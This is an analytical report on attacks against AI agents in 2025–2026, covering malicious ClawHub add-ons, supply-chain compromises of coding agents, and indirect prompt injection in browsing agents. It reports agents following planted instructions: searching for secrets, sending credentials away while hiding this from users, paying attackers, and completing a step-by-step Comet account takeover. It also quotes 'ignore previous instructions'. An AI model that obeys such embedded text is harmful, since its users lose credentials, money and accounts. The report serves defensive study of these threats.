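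By those figures, the malicious share fell from 12% to just under 8% in two weeks, while the number of malicious add-ons more than doubled. *SKILLLITE* (2026) gives a higher share, citing Cisco for over 800 malicious add-ons, or roughly 20% of the store, which implies a total of about 4,000. ClawHub probably passed that size in the first days of February, so the 20% may combine a later count of malicious add-ons with an earlier store total. These shares don't measure a user's chance of installing malware, because one person with a script can add hundreds of copies that nobody downloads.

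### 470 advisories after two quiet months

While criminals were filling the store with malicious add-ons, researchers began to examine OpenClaw's code. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University studied 470 advisories about OpenClaw dated between 31 January and 15 April 2026.

| Period | Advisories | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January–16 February | 73 | 4 |
| 17–28 February | 150 | 12–13 |
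| 1 March–15 April | 247 | 5 |

The code had been public since November, and some of the flaws were easy to find. For example, owners could tell OpenClaw to obey messages only from certain people. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, it identified these people by their display names as well as their permanent identifiers. If the owner had approved "alice", anyone who changed their display name to "alice" could give the agent orders. Similar mistakes account for 13 advisories across different messaging services, because developers had written each connection separately. The Telegram code had an automated test that checked that approval by username worked. When the developers fixed the flaw, they reversed the test to check that OpenClaw blocks such messages.

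The first of the 470 advisories came about 67 days after the first code, compared with a median honeymoon of 110 days in the study by Clark and colleagues. It came little more than a week after the surge, which suggests that its timing depended on OpenClaw's fame rather than on how long researchers needed to become familiar with the code. But the project was also changing very quickly. Steinberger was its only maintainer until January, and by late April it had more than 1,800 contributors, so some of the later advisories must concern code that was only weeks old. The first 73 advisories came from a coordinated audit, so their dates partly reflect its schedule.

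The gateway accounted for 121 advisories and the connections to messaging services for 119. Only 28, or 6%, concerned the distribution of add-ons, although criminals had been using add-ons since before the first advisory. Developers who set their priorities by the number of advisories would have been late to secure the add-on store. The gateway still needed work, since seven of its flaws were critical and another 47 were of high severity.

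### Exposed installations

Researchers also counted OpenClaw installations that anyone on the internet could reach. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but some owners opened it up so they could use it from elsewhere. Estimates of the number of exposed installations range from about 20,000 to 135,000.

The lowest figure, 21,639 installations on 31 January, comes from *OpenClaw in the Wild* by Censys, a company that scans the internet. Censys searched for control pages with Moltbot or Clawdbot in their titles. The project had changed its name to OpenClaw two days earlier, so the search may have missed the newest installations. Cruz, writing for the security company Bitsight in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports more than 30,000 installations between 27 January and 8 February, including machines that were online for only part of that period.

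The security company SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Counting addresses instead of installations would have lowered the result by more than a quarter. SecurityScorecard's count was still rising, and reached 135,000 in February according to longform.social, while Censys confirmed 63,070 on 31 March. The two companies measured different things, and an owner who closes the connection disappears from the count even if the software still has its flaws, so the drop doesn't prove that half the owners had made their installations safe.

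None of these figures estimates how many people use OpenClaw, since scans cannot detect installations that follow the default. They don't count break-ins either, because someone who finds an exposed gateway may still need a password or token to use it. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the exposed installations, or 1.4%, to earlier breaches, and Infosecurity Magazine took this as a sign that attacks were already happening. But these links do not show that the attackers came in through OpenClaw, since some of the machines may have had other weaknesses before anyone installed an agent on them.

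### How ClawHub's defences developed

ClawHub had no review process when the attacks began. OpenSourceMalware wrote to ClawHub's administrators and to Steinberger several times. Steinberger replied in early February, and OpenSourceMalware took his answer to mean that the team would not remove the add-ons, most of which were still available then. Removing individual add-ons did little good. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that a researcher identified a malicious add-on called clawhub on 2 February. The add-on was gone on 3 February, but the attacker was active again later that day.

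Steinberger's first general measure was a button for reporting add-ons. ClawHub automatically hid an add-on after more than three people had reported it, and each user could have up to 20 reports open at once. Such a system can deal with a few bad add-ons but not with mass uploads. Hiding hightower6eu's 354 add-ons would have taken four reports each, or 1,416 in total, from at least 71 people.

Automatic scanning came next. On 2 February, VirusTotal publicly offered to work with Steinberger on checking add-ons. The two sides announced a partnership on 7 February, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*. OpenClaw's announcement describes how the scanning works:

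1. ClawHub packs each new add-on into a file and computes a fingerprint from its contents.
2. If VirusTotal already has a verdict for that fingerprint, ClawHub uses it.
3. If not, a language model reads the whole add-on and summarises what it would do, whatever its description promises.
4. ClawHub approves harmless add-ons, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones.
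5. It scans every active add-on again each day, in case a harmless one has changed.

The defence build time was therefore about five days, if Steinberger decided on scanning only after VirusTotal's offer. That is exceptionally short, mainly because VirusTotal had already adapted its tool to read OpenClaw add-ons by 2 February. Zoom was similarly quick because it only had to switch on protections it already had. ClawHub's users still went without scanning for the 11 days after the first malicious add-on, which included both waves of uploads. Scanning the store also does not protect people who have already installed an add-on.

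OpenClaw admitted in the announcement that scanning was "not a silver bullet", because an attacker can write harmful instructions in ordinary language without including any known malware. The project also appointed Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher who had publicly criticised its weaknesses, as lead security adviser.

Later changes were narrower. ClawHub added its own scanner, ClawScan, and on 1 June announced that the chipmaker Nvidia would help to screen add-ons. On 17 June the company Manifold Security disclosed that 23 of 1,508 add-ons had names beginning with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/" although outsiders had published them. Underhill (2026), in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, treats this as a risk for the whole supply chain, since users would take such add-ons for official ones. DoNews' *23 Fake Official Skills Appear on ClawHub* (2026) reports no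 evidence of malicious code in them. ClawHub tightened its naming rules the same day and had removed all 23 by 19 June. This was the only time the store clearly acted before an attack. Rules on who may publish could also have been part of the original release, and they are far easier to introduce while a store is small.

### What attackers did after February

Scanning probably ended the mass uploads of identical files, which are the easiest for a fingerprint-based system to catch, but the attacks continued. Unit 42 looked for malicious add-ons still available on ClawHub between February and May and found five.

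Two of the five delivered Mac infostealers and posed as assistants for TradingView, a site for following financial markets. Their publisher uploaded them on 17 May with the same kind of false requirement that ClawHavoc had used in more than 300 add-ons. One passed ClawHub's automated checks and the other had received no verdict. This is a poor result for the scanners, because the trick was three and a half months old and security companies had described it in detail.

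In a third add-on, omnicogg, the attacker put a malicious command at the start of a file and then added 22 megabytes of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip very large files, so they never reached the command. The security company JFrog disclosed omnicogg in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

The remaining two contained no conventional malware. One, money-radar, gave financial advice to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering, and to recommend them with links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list after installation. The other, letssendit, had agents pay cryptocurrency into a common wallet so that its operator could buy a new token cheaply before anyone else and sell it as the price rose. These schemes depend on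 agents that can advise people or spend their money, so they are a better guide to future attacks than another infostealer would be.

Unit 42's count of five add-ons in four months isn't comparable with the earlier count of several hundred in a week, because it includes only those that ClawHub failed to block. We would also need the number that ClawHub blocked to tell whether attackers were trying less often. *SKILLLITE* also mentions a separate case that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, summarised in June. An add-on called DeepSeek-Claw, whose name drew on the fame of both DeepSeek and OpenClaw, tricked developers and their agents into running malicious installation steps.

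By summer, attackers were also using other stores. On 6 August, Zenity (2026) announced that it had found dozens of malicious add-ons in public collections. In the largest case, attackers had copied genuine add-ons and published them under very similar names on skills.sh, a store run by the cloud company Vercel. The copies were harmless at first. After many people had installed them, the attackers added instructions for the agent to collect passwords, keys and other credentials and send them elsewhere. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that Zenity found hundreds of empty add-ons whose names attackers had apparently reserved for later.

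A check at publication cannot detect this method because there is nothing malicious to find yet. ClawHub's daily scans are designed for this problem, but they work only if the scanner recognises the new instructions. Vercel and Microsoft removed the add-ons that Zenity identified, but anyone who had installed one still had to delete it by hand.

The method was still working at the end of the year. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that fake versions of popular add-ons for coding agents had been circulating since July. On 26 November, 487 public code repositories still contained the malware. One of the add-ons was still on skills.sh, marked as having passed three security audits.

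### How many people lost something

Despite these counts, there is little information about victims. In the best-documented case, which did not involve an add-on, an infostealer copied the OpenClaw folder from someone's computer on 13 February, according to Paubox's *First infostealer malware caught stealing OpenClaw AI agent credentials*. The security company Hudson Rock examined the stolen files. They included a token for connecting to the victim's agent, the private key that identified the victim's device, and the text files that described the agent's character and stored its memories of the owner. A thief could use the key to pose as the device, and the memory files probably contained private messages and appointments.

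Alon Gal, Hudson Rock's technology chief, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a version of Vidar, an infostealer on sale since 2018. It had no component made for OpenClaw and collected files of certain types and folders with certain names. The theft shows that existing malware became more harmful to people once they had installed an agent, but it does not count as an attack made for the product. Hudson Rock expects criminals to write dedicated components for agents' files, as they have done for Chrome and Telegram.

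Download counts are the only available evidence of how many people the malicious add-ons reached, and they are unreliable. Snyk saw 7,743 downloads for one add-on, clawhub, more than OpenSourceMalware attributed to everything hightower6eu had published. In March the security company Silverfort showed that anyone could raise an add-on's download count on ClawHub without logging in, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts*. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the ClawHavoc attackers had inflated their counts to rank higher in searches. The same caution applies to the 1.7 million installs that Zenity recorded for one family of cloned add-ons. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that this total counts downloads, not people, and many of them must date from when the clones were harmless.

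Silverfort's test provides better evidence of how far a malicious add-on could spread. The researchers used fake downloads to push their own add-on to the top of its category, and it then ran about 3,900 times in six days on machines in more than 50 cities. Some machines may have run it more than once, but a criminal using the same method could plausibly have reached hundreds of people or more within a week.

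An attacker would need far fewer than that. Koi says AMOS rents for $500 to $1,000 a month. At the earlier hypothetical value of $20 per victim, 50 victims a month would cover the higher rent. Even if only half of hightower6eu's nearly 7,000 downloads came from real users, the campaign would have paid for itself once about one in 70 of those users followed the instructions.

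## Attacks on coding agents and their users

The early attacks on OpenClaw users mostly tried to steal each victim's own cryptocurrency or passwords. Coding agents, which write and change software, usually run on developers' computers. Developers often hold keys to their employers' systems, and many publish code that other people install, so an attacker can earn as much from a few developers as from many ordinary users.

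### What a developer is worth to an attacker

The hypothetical figures used so far, including one victim per thousand users, are plausible for a consumer app. Now suppose the product is a coding agent. Each victim still yields $20, but one in 50 also has a key to a company's systems that the attacker can sell for $5,000. This adds an average of $100 per victim, so the average victim is worth $120 to the attacker.

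| Hypothetical attack | Preparation cost | Value per victim | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | $1,000 | $20 | 50,000 users |
| Coding agent | $1,000 | $120 | About 8,300 users |
| Coding agent, harder to attack | $5,000 | $120 | About 42,000 users |

Even if the coding agent took five times as much work to attack, it would break even before the consumer app.

Developers can also spread an infection through the code they publish. If each victim infects half another person on average, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two victims for each original one, which halves the break-even point. If the average is one or more, the malware spreads until somebody stops it, and the initial number of users hardly matters. This is a realistic possibility, since *Software Supply Chain Threat Landscape 2026* (Malik, 2026) found self-spreading malware in 24% of the 335 software supplier attacks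 with known methods.

The $5,000 is invented, but some real thefts have been far larger. Malik reports that a worm called Shai-Hulud probably compromised the browser extension of Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency service, and that the thieves took about $8.5 million from just over 2,500 wallets. They took an average of roughly $3,400 per wallet, compared with the two cents Flashback earned per infected Mac.

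Criminals here have divided the work of stealing access and profiting from it, which weakens Herley's objection that access is hard to turn into money. According to *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), a group called TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, steals developers' credentials and then sells them or works with ransomware and extortion gangs.

Coding agents passed these break-even points some time ago. Microsoft said in July 2025 that 20 million people had used GitHub Copilot since its launch, and in January 2026 that it had 4.7 million paying subscribers, though many of them may have used it only to complete lines of code. OpenAI said in February 2026 that more than a million developers had used its agent Codex in the previous month. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's annualised revenue was over $500 million by September 2025 and over $2.5 billion by February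 2026. These measures are not comparable, but each implies far more than 42,000 users.

### Amazon Q and Nx, summer 2025

In July 2025 an attacker reached users of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, through its official update. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) relays the attacker's account. On 13 July the attacker proposed a change to the public code of Amazon Q's extension for the editor VS Code, and obtained administrator access as a result. The attacker then added instructions for the agent to delete files until the computer was close to its factory state, as 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported. Amazon shipped the instructions in version 1.84.0 on 17 July.

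The code wiped no computers. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, found that a syntax error had stopped it from running. The attacker claimed to have broken it on purpose to expose Amazon's "security theater". That may be true, but Amazon's release process would also have let working code through.

Amazon acknowledged the tampering on 23 July and released a clean version the next day, according to TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*. Amazon also replaced the credentials the attacker had used. The tampered version had been available for about a week. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, but that total covers every version since its launch, so far fewer users probably received the tampered one.

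On 26 August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building and testing software. Developers download Nx millions of times a week from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. The attackers had used a flaw in the project's automated workflow to steal publishing access. The malware ran as soon as someone installed the package. It collected victims' passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets and posted them publicly in the victims' own GitHub accounts.

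The malware also checked whether the victim had the command-line version of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. If so, it prompted the agent to search the computer for files that might contain secrets. The attackers did not have to write all the search code themselves, and a program the owner trusted ran the search. Wiz found that this worked in hundreds of cases, although the AI tools sometimes refused.

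npm removed the packages within about five hours. By then, according to Wiz, the attackers had exposed more than a thousand working GitHub tokens, and over the next few days someone used stolen tokens to make thousands of private code repositories public. One theft went much further. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers who got from a developer's computer to full control of a company's cloud systems in less than 72 hours.

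Anthropic opened Claude Code to all its customers in May 2025 and said that use grew more than tenfold in three months. If the surge began in May, the attack delay for the Nx malware, which exploited installed coding agents, was about three months. The delay for OpenClaw was about five days, but attackers there could upload add-ons straight to a store, while the Nx attackers first had to break into a popular project.

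### Attacks in 2026

In January 2026 Koi described two malicious VS Code extensions with 1.5 million installs between them. Both were working AI coding assistants. Like any such assistant, they sent about 20 lines of code around the cursor to a server, which suggested what to write next, but they also sent much more of the user's code through three hidden channels. Trying them out first would not have revealed the problem. Malik describes a similar group of 15 fraudulent extensions for JetBrains editors, installed nearly 70,000 times, whose makers wanted the keys that developers use to pay for AI models.

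Other attackers compromised the libraries developers use to build AI products. In late March, TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising the security scanner Trivy and LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to models from different companies. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the attackers planted a program that stole cloud keys and GitHub tokens from the systems companies use to build software. Malik links the LiteLLM compromise to 33,000 exposed installations and to the theft of four terabytes of data from Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. The theft is firmer evidence of harm, because an exposed installation may not have had anything stolen. In a separate attack, a North Korean group took over one maintainer's account at Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, and poisoned more than 140 packages.

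In May, GitHub confirmed that thieves had used a poisoned VS Code extension to copy 3,800 code repositories, VentureBeat reported. VentureBeat also described a worm, circulating at the same time, that became destructive when its victim cancelled the stolen tokens. People usually respond to a theft by cancelling tokens first, so an analyst advised isolating and copying the machine before cancelling them.

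Attackers also altered projects so that coding agents would run malicious code. According to the security blog Halting Problems, someone used a contributor's stolen credentials on 5 June to change durabletask, a public project from Microsoft's cloud division. Opening the project in VS Code, or working on it with Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini, could then start a program that stole cloud credentials.

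Defenders usually remove a malicious package quickly, but its malware can stay active for months. In March, North Korean attackers put malware into axios, a JavaScript library with over 100 million downloads a week, and npm removed it within three hours. Malik found the malware still active at a healthcare organisation in July.

Malicious text files can go undetected for weeks. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) found an add-on that contained instructions for an agent to send away keys and tokens as "maintenance" and not to mention this to the user. No antivirus product had detected it after nearly two months.

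The public libraries took months to change their rules. Vanderlee and Carrera list three protections introduced in July 2026:

- npm's new version no longer runs a package's installation scripts unless the developer allows it.
- PyPI, the Python library that had blocked the fake DeepSeek packages, refuses new files for any release more than 14 days old. This stops an attacker with stolen credentials from poisoning an old version, as happened with LiteLLM.
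- Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updater, waits three days before it proposes a new version.

npm's change came almost 11 months after Nx. The defence build time may have been shorter, since npm's maintainers need not have decided on the change immediately, but it had not ended by July because developers still had to install the new version. The three-day wait would have kept both Nx and axios from anyone whose updates came only through Dependabot. It would not have helped with Amazon Q, whose tampered version stayed up for a week. A delay also works only if somebody examines new packages while everyone else is waiting.

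### Google's warning and ESET's counts

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, warned that AI coding tools had become a primary target. It covers activity that Google's analysts tracked in the second quarter, including break-ins investigated by Google's subsidiary Mandiant. Because the report is a collection of cases rather than a survey, it establishes that criminals target coding tools but not how often.

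Google gave two reasons why these tools had increased the risk, according to *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026). There is much more open-source software for AI systems than before, and developers who work faster with AI probably check other people's code less carefully. The second reason is plausible, but Google presented it as a likely effect and had not measured it.

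The main example was Dustmaker, TeamPCP's credential stealer, which hides files in the project folders where Claude Code and Cursor keep their settings. Developers seldom look there. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) adds that some malware contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. These were probably meant to make an AI-based security scanner refuse to read the file and miss the malicious code further down. Google expected other criminals to copy these methods, partly because TeamPCP's malware had become public.

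Between March and May 2026, the security company ESET analysed about 900,000 add-ons from popular collections, covering AI agents of every kind, not only coding agents (ESET, 2026). Its scanners pick out add-ons that need a closer look and label what their files do, such as downloading other programs or reading credentials. The full report, published on 8 July, allows a comparison over the three months.

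| Add-ons scanned by ESET | Start of period | End of period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60,000 | Almost 900,000 | 15-fold |
| Suspicious | About 10,000 | Over 25,000 | 2.5-fold |
| Malicious | About 600 | Over 3,000 | 5-fold |
| Malicious share | 1.0% | 0.3% | |

The number of malicious add-ons ESET found rose fivefold, but their share of the add-ons it scanned fell by about two thirds. Either harmless add-ons multiplied faster than malicious ones, or ESET scanned the most suspicious collections first and cleaner ones later. The figures cover only what ESET scanned, so they don't show which explanation is right.

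ESET's definition of malicious is also broad. It includes add-ons for testing a network's defences, which could help someone attack a third party but don't necessarily harm the person who installs them. It also includes a video tool that used the owner's key for Gemini, because its author could later change the instructions and steal the key. Not all of the 3,000 are therefore attacks on users. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) treats the findings partly as evidence that criminals are using agents to carry out attacks, which is a separate problem from attacks on people who use agents.

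### Weaknesses shown in tests

Researchers have demonstrated several other ways to attack coding agents, and most depend on an agent accepting a name or file that nobody has checked. AI models sometimes invent names for software packages or projects. An attacker who guessed such a name could register it and wait for an agent to request it. *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* (Cawley, 2026) reports that researchers found nine popular AI platforms vulnerable to this attack.

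Mistakes in documentation can have the same effect. Many websites now publish a guide written for AI agents. Researchers examined 6,214 sites belonging to defence contractors, technology companies and other large firms, and found that the guides on 120 of them, about 2%, pointed to packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that the researchers registered some of these names and put harmless packages there. Within an hour, a computer at a Fortune 500 company had installed one, and a few dozen other installations followed. The test showed that the weakness affects real companies, but no criminals took part.

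Projects that developers download can carry settings and instructions for an agent. OECD's *Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant Vulnerability Exposes Cloud Credentials* (June 2026) recorded a critical flaw in Amazon Q. The assistant ran commands from a project's settings files without asking the user, which could have let an attacker steal cloud credentials. The flaw was unrelated to the 2025 tampering.

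Unlike the other two weaknesses, this one had already attracted criminals. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe a fake coding test that included a settings folder for the agent Cursor. A file in that folder downloaded and ran an attacker's program. Someone submitted the file to VirusTotal on 19 March, and no antivirus engine there detected it for several days. The attack resembled North Korean campaigns that lure developers with technical challenges. The researchers also found two settings files that made Claude Code send its traffic through an unknown company's server instead of directly to Anthropic. Whoever ran the server could have read the user's code, but the researchers didn't establish that anyone had.

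### Are coding agents only bystanders?

Attacks on open-source software were increasing anyway. The Open Source Security Foundation's count of malicious packages rose by 1,444% from 2024 to 2025, according to Vanderlee and Carrera, though part of the rise may reflect better detection. One view is that criminals want developers' credentials and would have attacked the same libraries if coding agents did not exist. On this view, agents appear in the reports because developers now have them on their computers.

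Several cases support this explanation. Axios is a general library with no particular connection to AI. Microsoft (2026) described a February campaign against developers in which some malicious projects ran code through an ordinary VS Code feature when someone opened and trusted them, which didn't require an AI agent. Trend Micro found that the fake Claude Code was one of several lures in a larger campaign. SANS, a security training organisation, reported that TeamPCP was making simple attempts to guess passwords until late 2025. TeamPCP may therefore have turned to AI libraries because they were within reach.

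Most of the attacks Malik counted also had no connection with AI, which played a part in 85 of 461 incidents (18%) between January and July 2026. That category covers attackers who used AI to produce their malware, so AI products were the target in fewer cases. The share peaked at 28% in February, when criminals were flooding ClawHub, but Malik lists only 22 new incidents for that month. If the percentage refers to those, about six involved AI.

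But some of the malware contains parts that would be useless on a computer without a coding agent. The Nx attackers wrote prompts for three named AI tools, and whoever altered durabletask added files for three AI products as well as VS Code. Dustmaker's use of agents' folders is weaker evidence, since it uses them partly to hide. Vanderlee and Carrera also mention a case in which a coding agent helped to add a malicious North Korean package to a legitimate cryptocurrency project, though the attackers may not have planned for an agent to do this.

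Better data could separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | If attackers follow coding agents | If agents are bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Attack rate among packages with similar download numbers | Higher for AI packages | About the same |
| Malware samples | A growing share has parts made for agents | Almost all work the same way without an agent |
| Installations of malicious packages | Agents make a larger share of these than of all installations | The two shares are equal |
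| Timing | Attacks rise after a particular agent's surge | Attacks rise steadily, whichever agent is popular |

Comparing attack rates would be the most useful. Malik's 18% means little without that comparison, because if AI packages also made up 18% of the packages worth attacking, attackers would be showing no preference for them. The installation records would need a similar comparison, because agents now do much of the choosing and installing of packages, so they will install more malicious ones even if no attacker is targeting them.

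Criminals probably came for developers' credentials and then adapted their malware to the agents they found. The Nx malware would have stolen tokens without AI, and adding the requests to the agents took little work. Snifula's author similarly extended existing spyware to Firefox in 2006. An attacker who adapts existing malware has to recover only the cost of the addition, so the break-even point for attacking a new coding agent can be far lower than the 8,300 users in the worked example.

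## Attacks on agents that browse the web

Attackers have mostly reached coding agents through software that a developer or an agent installed. They may be able to reach an agent that browses the web just by putting text on a page it reads. Researchers showed this soon after the first well-known AI browsers came out, but as of late 2026 there is still little evidence that criminals make money this way.

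### How a web page redirects an agent

A browsing agent works in the same cycle as OpenClaw. A browser carries out the model's actions, such as clicking a link, and sends the model the content of the open page. The model therefore receives the user's request and the website's text together, and must determine which to follow.

Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe a test attack on Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity:

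1. The attacker posts a comment on the discussion site Reddit, with instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag.
2. A user opens the page and clicks the button that asks Comet to summarise it.
3. Comet sends part of the page to its model without separating the user's words from the website's.
4. Following the comment, the agent opens the user's Perplexity account page and copies the email address.
5. It requests a one-time login code from Perplexity, using the site's address with an extra dot at the end. The browser treats this as a different site, where the user is not yet logged in.
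6. It opens Gmail, where the user is logged in, and reads the code.
7. It posts the email address and the code in a reply to the comment, and the attacker uses them to take over the account.

After the click in step 2, the user does nothing more. The attacker doesn't need to control Reddit or find a flaw in Gmail.

A browser rule called the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, normally prevents one website from reading another's data. An agent can get around the rule because it acts for the user, who is allowed to read both sites. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers that include agents in early 2026. In four of them, text planted on one page could make the agent read data from another site, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026).

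No complete fix is known because language models can't reliably tell instructions from data when both arrive in the same stream of text, which Unit 42 calls a key cause of the problem. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs data as a command, but language models have no equivalent barrier. Training a model to ignore every instruction on a page wouldn't work, because users often want an agent to follow some of them, such as the steps for returning a parcel.

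Developers can label the page's text as untrusted or train the model to prioritise the user's instructions. Both measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but attackers can keep rewording their text until one version works. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that this problem can't be solved once and then left alone.

Other defences limit what a deceived agent can do. Chaikin and Sahib recommend checking each proposed action against the user's request, asking the user to confirm sensitive steps, and keeping agent features separate from ordinary browsing. These measures would have stopped the Comet attack at several points, since summarising a page does not require email access. They also make agents less convenient, and confirmation requests do not protect users who approve them without reading.

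### The first demonstrations

Perplexity released its Comet browser to its highest-paying subscribers on 9 July 2025. Sixteen days later, Chaikin and Sahib's team at Brave, a rival browser maker, reported a flaw in it. Perplexity introduced a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. The flaw appeared to be fixed on 13 August, and Brave published the details a week later. Later tests showed that similar attacks still worked.

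OpenAI released its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, on 21 October 2025, and researchers had demonstrated prompt injections against it by the next day. According to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page by one of the Brave researchers, OpenAI had prepared for such attacks and adopted several of Brave's recommendations. On the day Atlas came out, Willison (2025) commented on new attacks reported by Brave and remained "deeply skeptical" of browser agents as a whole.

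Researchers are still demonstrating attacks on browsing agents after more than a year of defensive work. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the security company LayerX got Atlas, Comet and other tools to bypass their safeguards. LayerX's web page presented the task as a game with its own rules. Horne (2026) reports in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* that all six tools LayerX tested leaked data, and that most of their makers had not fixed the problem by the end of June. In July, four research teams broke AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, in four different ways within ten days (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*).

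The 16 days for Comet and the single day for Atlas run from release to tests by researchers, so they don't measure how long criminals took to attack after a surge in popularity. They do show that a lack of technical knowledge did not hold criminals back for long.

### How much prompt injection is on the web

Three studies published in 2026 looked for planted instructions on real websites. The most detailed is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026). They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 telltale phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then checked the matches, partly by hand, to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

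Google searched several monthly editions of the same archive and used its Gemini model to sort the matches before people reviewed them. Unit 42 used data from its parent company's security products.

| Study | Sample | Findings | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, October 2025 | 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages | About 1% sought to steal secrets or run damaging commands |
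| Google | Archives of 2–3 billion pages each | Malicious cases up 32% from November 2025 to February 2026 | Not published |
| Unit 42 | Size not published | 12 cases described in detail | At least 38% of high or critical severity |

In the first study, about eight pages in every million contained an injection. The 1% figure comes from a larger collection of 15,387 injections, including some found through two other search services. Only 13 of these were meant to obtain secrets or the AI system's instructions, and 157 contained commands for actions such as deleting a database. More than half were meant to make an AI system produce rubbish. Many others were instructions not to reuse the site's content or attempts to expose automated visitors. Another 1,521, about 10%, promoted a product, source or person, which may be dishonest but rarely threatens the agent's user.

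Unit 42's share is much higher mainly because Unit 42 rates an injection by the harm it would do if it worked. A hidden comment telling an AI system to "delete your database" counts as critical, even if hardly any agent that reads it has a database to delete. The 38% combines data destruction (14.2%), attempts to get past automated content checks (9.5%), promotion of malicious sites (8.1%) and unauthorised payments (6.2%). The 9.5% comes from Unit 42's text. Its chart gives 5.5% for the same category, but the chart's slices add up to roughly 100% only if that figure is replaced with 9.5%.

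Google's 32% increase in malicious injections is the only measure of growth. At that rate, they would triple in a year. But Google gave no count, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google found few attempts to steal data, and none made much use of the methods researchers had published in 2025. Most of the people who wrote the injections seemed to be running experiments or playing pranks.

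Many of the injections are also older than the browsers they might affect. Khodayari and colleagues found that 66% of the affected pages with archived copies from a year earlier, about nine months before Comet's release, already contained an injection then. Website owners were mostly reacting to programs that collect text for AI companies, so the total is weak evidence of whether criminals have followed users to browsing agents.

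### The few cases that look like crime

In December 2025 Unit 42 found a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount, with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. The attackers used tiny text, invisible characters, several languages and code that assembled the message only after the page had loaded. Unit 42 knew of no such attack that had got past an advertising checker in actual use. Two other sites contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account.

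*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes the clearest attempt to steal from agents' users. Criminals built a website for a fake Python library and filled it with search terms so that coding agents would find it when looking for help. In hidden text, they told the agent that it could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, and gave a payment link. The page could also request a payment in cryptocurrency and then display a fake key. Zscaler traced ten such sites to one GitHub account. One of them, a fake blog for runners, is also among Unit 42's 12 cases, so the two companies' findings are not entirely independent.

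Zscaler tested the page on an agent that could make payments without a spending limit, using 26 models. The agent paid when it ran on four of them, two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini. The criminals' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested and so probably came from other schemes. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, and the criminals may have treated agents as an extra source of income.

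Unit 42 published its cases in early March 2026, so payment traps for agents were online within eight months of Comet's release. None of these reports confirms that an agent's user lost money. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that prompt injection on web pages is "not yet a dominant threat".

### Why criminals have made so little use of it

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, try to explain why most internet users seem to escape harm each year when so many attacks are possible. They argue that someone who attacks a large population must make a profit on average, counting the attempts that fail. The name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding that name for a million customers would cost far more than the information is worth.

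The same test applies to the Comet demonstration. Suppose 100,000 people read a page with planted text, and one in 1,000 asks an agent to summarise it. Half of these 100 people are logged in to their email, the attack works on one in ten of those, and each victim is worth $20 to the attacker. The attacker earns $100 from five victims. If the attack cost $1,000 to prepare, the attacker loses $900, even though the attack works as the researchers showed.

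| Share of readers who use an agent | Victims | Income | Result after $1,000 in costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | $100 | $900 loss |
| 1% | 50 | $1,000 | Break-even |
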